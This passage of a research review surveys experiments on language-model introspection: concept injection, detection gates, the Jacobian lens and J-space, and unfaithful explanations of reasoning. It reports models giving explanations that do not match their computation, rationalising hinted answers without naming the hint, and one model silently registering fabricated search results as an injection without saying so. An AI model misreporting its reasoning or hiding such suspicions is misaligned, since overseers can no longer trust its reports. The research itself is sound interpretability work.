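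Such a comparison could come from ordinary next-token prediction, since tracking how predictable each token was helps a network predict the next one. Lindsey suggests that the comparison may reuse predictions the model has already cached. The most effective layer for this experiment was only slightly past the middle of the network, and the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts did not work at all. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general view of their own states.

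He also tested whether models can control their activations. When he told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, their activations represented the concept more strongly than when he told them not to, though even then it was usually above its normal level. Ji-An and colleagues had reported a similar ability. In both cases, the model may be using the same machinery that brings up a topic it has to write about, which doesn't require awareness of the result.

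### Noticing without naming

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the test on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large ones, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At their best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent, but they named the right concept in at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent, respectively. The naming rates are the ones to compare with Lindsey's 20 per cent, because he required a model to both detect the injection and name the concept. They may be too high, because the grading instructions would accept "animal" for "deer".

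Neither model raised a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent.

Qwen guessed a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had been faintly detecting the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "storm" for "lightning".

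Lederman and Mahowald then looked for ways to affect naming without affecting detection. In one experiment, they put the concept word in the model's earlier turn, where the model could read it. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was in the later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The timing of the guesses also suggested that naming is separate from detection. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

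They conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects something unusual but guesses what it is. If the injection continues, it eventually causes the right word to appear in the reply. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

This convincingly explains where the names come from, but it does not show that the information about content is lost. *Latent Introspection* found that, after the injection had stopped, the cache still held information that distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such traces can persist without the detection mechanism using them. Some concepts are also much easier to detect than others, so "content-agnostic" cannot mean that all are equally easy.

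### How the report arises

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the steps from injection to answer in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of his work, but others can repeat the analysis because the model is open. The team used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into features, many of them tied to a recognisable kind of text.

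Researchers found that Gemma answers "No" by default when asked whether something has been injected into its activations. Late in the network, "gate" features push the answer towards "No", and they are most active when there is no injection. In layers soon after the injection point, other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. With enough suppression, the model can report a detection.

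The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Resetting 200 gate features on injected trials to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying gate values from injected trials into runs without an injection made the model report injections that had not happened, up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates therefore control much, but not all, of the report.

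There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them has much effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. Both kinds feed into the same gates. The injected concept affects which carriers respond, but the gates mainly determine whether the model answers "No", and naming the concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers. This helps explain how a model can detect an injected concept without naming it.

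Post-training is essential to this behaviour. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage responsible using OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training. After the model was trained on example replies, its false alarms still outnumbered its correct detections. It could first distinguish trials with an injection from those without after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one.

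When that stage was repeated with 5,000 pairs, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When the model was trained on only the better reply from each pair, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, so the effect seems to come from the contrast between good and bad replies, although nobody has yet explained why. In Gemma, the main gate's characteristic response was much weaker before post-training, which suggests that post-training builds part of the mechanism rather than just getting the model to use it.

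Post-training also suppresses detection. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and often to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusal, its detection rate for moderate-strength injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the rate at which it both detected and correctly named them rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Training a model specifically to detect injections can improve detection further.

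*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task that needs no grader. The model is given ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer is scored, so the model has no text of its own to reread. On injected trials, accuracy averaged 54 per cent for Qwen3 4B, 44 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 66 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten positions.

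These small models did better than Lindsey's results might suggest. However, Zou and colleagues first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the averages do not describe concepts in general. Performance without an injection also varied, and Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the components that fetch information from other token positions. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models most often named that token. Resetting the gate heads could suppress the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

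Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered for detection in the larger Gemma. The results may differ partly because the tasks differ, since only attention can carry information about one token to another position, and partly because Zou and colleagues chose their gate heads as a group. In both studies, deciding whether to report a change was partly separate from working out its details.

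### A bias towards "yes", or confusion

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question it would normally answer "no". Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Godet (2025) on Mistral 22B, in which injection shifted the scores towards "yes" about as much for the detection question as for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

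Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection had little effect on answers to most plain factual questions, but it had more effect when the questions closely imitated the detection prompt. When they told Qwen that they might give it the sensation of having hands, it claimed to feel hands 29 per cent of the time under injection at one setting. It also agreed, in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

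In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers took it as evidence of direct access to internal states that, at some layers, self-reports were more frequent than reports about another model. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the prompt about another model was longer, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself also produced few detections. With a short prompt about another model, the gap between the two narrowed but often remained.

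So part of the detection rate in these models is probably bias, and we can't treat 53.9 per cent as the share of injections that Qwen noticed. But bias does not explain the whole rate. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected for these comparisons, detection stayed above the rates for hands and cows. They also converted activations from intermediate layers directly into token probabilities, and found that injection had raised "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers even when the models answered "no" to the detection question. On plain control questions, injection mostly lowered "yes" relative to "no".

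Macar and colleagues tested the idea that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". If a single direction were responsible for detection, injecting the difference between two concepts might trigger it, but injecting the same difference with its sign reversed should not. For 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, both versions triggered detection.

Another explanation is that injection confuses the model. An out-of-place vector could flatten the probabilities of the next token, which is to say raise their entropy. Suppose that "no" leads "yes" by a score of *d* and that these are the only two answers. Then

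$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

and if confusion cuts the lead from 4 to 2, "yes" rises from about 2 to about 12 per cent, although nothing in the model has detected anything. This would look just like a low detection rate with hardly any false alarms.

The controls on unrelated questions are evidence against general confusion, which should have the same effect on any question with a firm "no". The location task is better evidence. Confusion could make a model abandon "none", but its answers would then spread over the ten positions and would rarely be right more than a tenth of the time. Zou and colleagues found accuracies four to seven times as high. When they injected random vectors of the same size instead of concepts, accuracy fell below chance, so the size of the disturbance was not enough to produce the result. This is also evidence against the simple detector that Singh and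 colleagues imagined, which responds only to the size of the activations.

### When the prompt causes the anomaly

Even a model that passes all these tests may be detecting something other than an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey's trials are either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations unchanged but start the prompt with text saying that the model is obsessed with some concept and must relate everything to it.

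When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and injected trials but also frequently labelled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9 per cent of injected trials and 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials.

The researchers then let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows, in per cent:

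| What happened | Reported nothing | Reported an injection | Reported prompt manipulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After a real injection, the model reported a manipulated prompt almost as often as an injection. It also missed more than half of the prompt manipulations, although they were visible in the text. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, which is right if the test is of reliable reporting. But the answers were not random, because the model reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt. That difference varied a lot between concepts, and with another wording, the model favoured the answer "injection" and did little better than chance.

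Noticing an anomaly in one's own state can be a form of introspection even when the cause is misidentified or unknown. A prompt that makes a model focus on a concept also changes its activations, so a model that then reported an intrusive thought would be partly right about its state but wrong about the cause. People can likewise notice that they are anxious without knowing why. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. When they put the concept words themselves among the ten tokens in their task and injected nothing, the models located the words poorly, so anomalous text alone was not enough for the models to do the task well.

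Singh and colleagues agree that knowing the source of a state is not the same as introspecting on it, and that a model could pass their test without any second-order representation. They reject the inference that a model that detects injections is monitoring its activations, and on the present evidence they are right. The experiments do show that a change invisible in the text can cause some models to report that something is wrong, and that this effect is not just a general bias or confusion. But many models fail to report most injections. When models do report one, the content they name is often a guess, and their explanation of the cause cannot be trusted.

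Researchers do not yet know whether the gates in Gemma represent an abnormal state or merely react to one. Ordinary training does not include concept injections, so a mechanism that detects them must have developed for some other purpose, which is also unknown.

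## Which internal representations can be put into words

Most of a model's representations come from its own processing of the text, and concept injection gives little idea of how many of these it could report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the output instead, looking for representations that Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not the words ever appear. They then tested what else those representations do. Lindsey supervised the project, so it comes from the same Anthropic group as the injection experiments.

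### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. For each number that goes into a calculation and each number that comes out, it gives the change in the second that follows from a small change in the first. Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table for the residual stream, from layer $\ell$ at token position *t* to the final layer at position *t'*, which can be the same position or any later one. They include later positions because an activation can affect words that the model produces many tokens afterwards. They then average the tables over positions and over 1,000 short texts resembling pre-training data:

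$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by that matrix instead of running the remaining layers, and then apply the network's usual last step, in which a matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

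Here "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the sampling formula with a temperature of 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would make more likely, now or later, in an average context.

Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If someone has asked a model to answer "yes" when it is thinking of a fruit, a representation of oranges makes "yes" more likely. In a recipe, the same representation might make "marmalade" more likely. Averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, these effects nearly vanish, leaving a general tendency to say "orange".

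An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. It works well in late layers but mostly produces noise in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. On one question that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

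Many of the words it finds appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the top tokens partway through the word "crookedly" included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers, they switched to the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

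### The size of the J-space

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token, such as "Soccer". The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce any activation at all. To pick out a special part of the activations, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They look for the closest approximation of the form

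$$h_\ell\approx\sum_i c_i v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0$$

in which at most *k* of the amounts $c_i$ are above zero. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a mixture can produce. The mixture closest to a given activation is that activation's J-space part, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

The choice of *k* is somewhat arbitrary, but the researchers kept it to about 25 because, in the middle layers, adding another vector after that typically improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. These vectors never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions could explain.

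The J-space has recognisable content only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the network's depth. In earlier layers, little of the lens's output makes sense. Within this range, the same concepts often stay at the top of the lens's ranking from one token to the next. In later layers, the top tokens are mostly predictions of the next token.

Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. After a model had read the single word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After it had read the first few words in a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present, including those it had not yet read, so the vectors were apparently representing the category together. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two were present in a single layer.

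### Reports that follow the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model duly answered "Soccer". To find out whether the answer depended on that representation, they exchanged it for another. If *V* is a matrix with the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" as its columns, the exchange is

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{+}h$$

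where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. The two numbers in *c* say how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Nothing else in the activation changes. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

The researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's words, which makes this result less surprising. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept can also produce a report. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps across fourteen categories of items for the model to think of, scaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent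 for the remainder and 88 per cent for the pure token vectors.

The equal scaling favours the J-space part. The remainder is almost four times as long in the original concept vector (variance is proportional to the square of length), so it was bound to look weaker per unit of length. But in a version of the injection test that corrects for this, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength at which the J-space part worked well.

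The remainder's small effect might have depended on the J-space, because later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their normal values throughout the network, the remainder's effect on the swaps fell to zero.

The injection test may also help explain why models guess wrong when they report an injected thought. Gurnee and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, then looked at which concept the model would name. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word already ranked near the top in the lens while the model was reading the question, at the comma after "If so". Injecting the vector for "lightning" during the question made the model name lightning instead, though only when it had to say what the thought was. So a confabulated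 answer can have an internal source that precedes it. This may also be true of the "apple" that Lederman and Mahowald kept getting from Qwen.

Reasoning also depends on the J-space, and this result depends less on how the researchers built the lens. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which it never names. When the researchers swapped the internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a larger set, the researchers found the representation of the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of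 trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

### A Spanish passage and the length of a line

A model can use information in one task without that information appearing in its reports. Gurnee and colleagues call processing automatic if it does not depend on the J-space, and they tested the idea with short passages that never name the language they are written in.

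In one example, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the word for hello as "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones, although the swap had changed the J-space's label for the surrounding text to French.

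Across eight passages, when a question required the model to name the language or reason from it, the answer followed the swap almost every time. The swap hardly affected how the model continued the text or spotted the inserted sentence. Yet the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. The name was available to report throughout, but the model did not use it to keep writing in Spanish. A word found in the J-space may therefore not be the cause of what the model is doing.

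A model can therefore also give a false report while still behaving correctly. With the swap in place, the model's description of the passage was false, but the correct information still reached whatever kept its Spanish fluent. Someone who relied on the description would conclude that the model had misread the passage.

The second example involves information that does not normally enter the J-space. A model continuing text with a fixed line width has to track the length of each line to break the next one in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but the lens found no numbers anywhere in the prompt while the model continued one such passage. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on where the model ended the line, as one would expect if there were no numbers to replace.

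When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same replacement changed the answer to 65. When the researchers asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", for "forty", and the replacement changed this to "S", for "sixty". Numbers appeared at more positions than before, although the model never wrote one. The pattern held across eleven passages.

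Some information that a model uses silently can enter its reports when someone asks for it. The model did not represent the line length in words while it was writing, but it did once it was asked. It is therefore risky to judge what a model can report from what it is ready to say during another task.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two requests before the same passage. The model had to either predict the next word, which was an adjective, or name that word's part of speech. It could do both, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when it was asked for the part of speech. Because the request came first, the experiment shows that a model can prepare a label while reading, but not that it could later recover any detail from a passage it had read for another purpose.

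Requests can also put false labels in the J-space. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much more active in the J-space, but a separate measure of the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. Real Python code moved that measure strongly. In the opposite case, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the measure for tense, but the word "past" ranked low in the J-space. The words a model is ready to use about a text can therefore differ from how the rest of the network represents it.

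### What a model loses without its J-space

Swapping a single concept tests one piece of information at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space to see which abilities depend on it as a whole. At each token, over a band of middle layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-space vectors. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not just stop the model from saying its next word. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, using an unmodified Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

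| Effect of removing the J-space | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step factual questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Much worse without written working than with it | Mathematical word problems, tested both ways |

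On the two-step questions, the heaviest version of the deletion reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The effect on ordinary text was much smaller, and at most positions the model's next-word prediction changed little. Where it did change, the model tended to produce something plausible but generic, as if information about the topic or the historical setting were missing.

The mathematics result makes sense because a model that writes out its steps can read them back, so it has less need to hold them in its activations.

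The tasks that suffered and those that didn't do not divide neatly into thought and habit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The drop on trivia questions contradicts this, unless the model needs the J-space to produce a fact but not to recognise it among several options. Some of the damage to sonnets and translations may also have come from deleting words that the model was planning to write later. The deletion left only the most likely next tokens in place, and Gurnee and colleagues found elsewhere that a planned rhyme is present in the J-space well before the model writes it.

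A single concept can also play different roles at different depths. In one test, a sentence described France without naming it, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected how well the model named the described country, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. This may be relevant to Ackerman's Second Chance Game, in which models often failed to avoid their own earlier answers, because avoiding an answer apparently requires something that giving it does not.

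The researchers also removed part of the J-space while models described their stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became flat and mechanical. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. Removing part of the J-space made descriptions just as flat when the models wrote about someone else, such as a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The J-space therefore seems to supply the language of experience whoever the subject is. We can't conclude from this result that the J-space contained an experience the models were describing, or tell whether their descriptions of themselves are accurate.

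### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues took the workspace idea from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processors working in parallel without awareness. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processors at once, which makes it available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness and distinguish it from subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

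Some of the evidence that the model broadcasts J-space content comes from its weights. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplifies J-space vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A few attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one token to later ones. When the researchers disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of other heads did not lower the rate.

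Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. On their view, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They require two properties for consciousness, global availability and self-monitoring. They think the J-space has the first and see preliminary signs of the second.

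They also point out important differences. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or doesn't, and they call this sudden transition ignition. They initially objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown anything like it. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors of two country names and used the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they represented one country or the other, switching abruptly when the proportions crossed some threshold.

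Dehaene and Naccache think this points to a limited-capacity system, but they do not consider ignition fully demonstrated. They had also suggested looking for interference between tasks. When a model did arithmetic silently, the answer appeared among the lens's top five tokens on 95 per cent of trials. This fell to 72 per cent when the model also had to hold a concept such as citrus fruits in mind. Holding two concepts at once caused almost no interference. In people, by contrast, the workspace can hold only one representation at a time.

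Another difference is that loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a deep network may imitate some of this over successive layers, and that producing tokens and reading them back also forms a loop. They add that Claude has no body or lasting episodic memory, and that its sense of self differs from a person's.

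Self-monitoring matters more for introspection than global availability does. A model with global availability can report "spider" when it is thinking of a spider, but it may not have the second-order representation that Lindsey and Singh et al. require.

The most suggestive evidence comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues told models to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. In Sonnet 4.5, words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93 per cent of trials and "damn" on 82 per cent, but neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the same model before post-training, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent.

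Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its own lapse. But suppression almost always failed, leaving hardly any successful trials for comparison, so the words could be a response to the instruction itself. People who are told not to think of something usually do, and a model could have learned that from text without monitoring anything. A better test would use a task at which the model sometimes succeeds, to see whether "damn" appears only when it fails.

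Anthropic published the response together with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems. Butlin and Long earlier led a survey that derives possible indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space makes it possible to check some of these indicators directly, but the theories disagree about what to look for. According to one, consciousness requires processing to loop back on itself, which appears to rule out a standard language model whatever its J-space contains.

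### Whether content outside the J-space is unreportable

The line-length experiment shows that a model may be able to report some of what lies outside the J-space, even though the J-space makes up only 10 per cent of its activations. The lens measures what an activation makes a model likely to say in an average context, and the model might say something different when asked the right question. If a representation affects the output only when a particular question is in the context, averaging over a thousand other texts will make that effect almost invisible.

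The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one vector for each token, but many ordinary words are made up of several tokens. On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest result from the lens was "phot". Claude can talk about photosynthesis, so in this case the lens missed a concept that the model could report.

To handle words that span several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude wrote passages leading up to it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. These vectors worked about equally well for long and short words, while the original lens got much worse as the number of tokens increased. When the researchers used them to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed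 from Russian to German. Swapping the tokens that begin the two names did not work.

Numbers may have a similar problem, even though many are single tokens. In an experiment that changed the subject of simple questions, swapping one country for another redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another never did at the normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the lens's vectors for those words. A list of separate words also leaves out how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought or a confused one.

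The lack of readable content in early layers is also ambiguous. The lens might fail there because it approximates everything between an early layer and the last one with a single matrix. The blended country names are some evidence that the boundary is real, because the researchers first found the abrupt switch without the lens. But this shows only that something changes at that depth, not that a model could never put earlier content into words.

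Models seem unable to use some of their information to answer certain questions. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent the same fact about a character in two formats, one while the text is discussing that character and another afterward. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions about the fact. Much of the information outside the J-space is bookkeeping, such as whether a digit is the first in a page range. For most of the information outside the J-space, nobody has tested whether a suitable request would bring it in, and researchers do not yet know what determines which representations enter.

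A model also does not always report what is in its J-space, even when it could. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started its reply for it with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space straight after the choice, but the model still went on to argue for the rejected option 88 per cent of the time. In another case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and "fake" and "injection" dominated the lens while it read them. Its reply mentioned neither the results nor any suspicion about them.

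All these experiments used Anthropic's models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Opus. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try it on open models. The third invited commentary, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. This makes it less likely that the lens works only on Claude. Figures such as 25 active vectors and a range from 38 to 92 per cent of depth describe Claude models and may not hold for other models.

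Even where the lens works well, it tends to find the results of a computation rather than how the model reached them. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. It also contained "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space. The model was ready to report 21 but not how it got there, which may be one reason models give wrong accounts of their own arithmetic.

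## Explanations that do not match the computation

A model that has inferred that an animal is a spider may be able to report "spider" without representing how it reached that answer, because the method consists of many features affecting one another across the layers. The model could then answer "What are you thinking of?" with a result it has already computed, but answering "How did you do that?" would require a description of the computation.

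Pre-training does little to make that description accurate. After "36 + 59 =", the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "95" more probable, and any weights that produce 95 will work. Elsewhere in the training text, it adjusts the weights to predict people's explanations of how they add numbers. The model can therefore learn one circuit (a set of connected features that does a particular job) for adding and another for describing addition. Nothing in pre-training compares the two, because the explanations in the training text describe how people add.

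### Adding 36 and 59

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the standard example, in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which approximate the network's computation on one prompt as a set of features and estimate how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer.

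Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path roughly estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

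When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. To check whether the model had used that method this time, they also traced the answer in the conversation where it gave the explanation, and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since one path does add 6 and 9. But where the explanation describes a carry, the graph shows a separate estimate of the total. There is also good evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. They are active even when the model predicts the year in a journal citation, which it can get by adding the volume number to a year just before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

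This is one case in one fairly old model, and attribution graphs capture only part of what a network does. Still, the case fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do some of its addition by automatic processing, outside the J-space.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, because the model writes the steps first and uses them as input for the text that follows. This can lead researchers to treat the steps as a record of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought do so.

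Under one definition, a chain of thought is faithful if it correctly identifies the causes of the answer, even if it omits many internal details. The stated steps must affect the conclusion, and the conclusion must depend on them rather than on something else. The chain must also include every critical cause. The last condition is that the steps be logically sound. This is odd, since an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it, and the definition's proponents concede that it isn't strictly necessary.

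Researchers usually test whether an explanation leaves out a cause by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete explanation should mention it. In an early version of this test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues began the prompt with worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. On the question that followed, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen.

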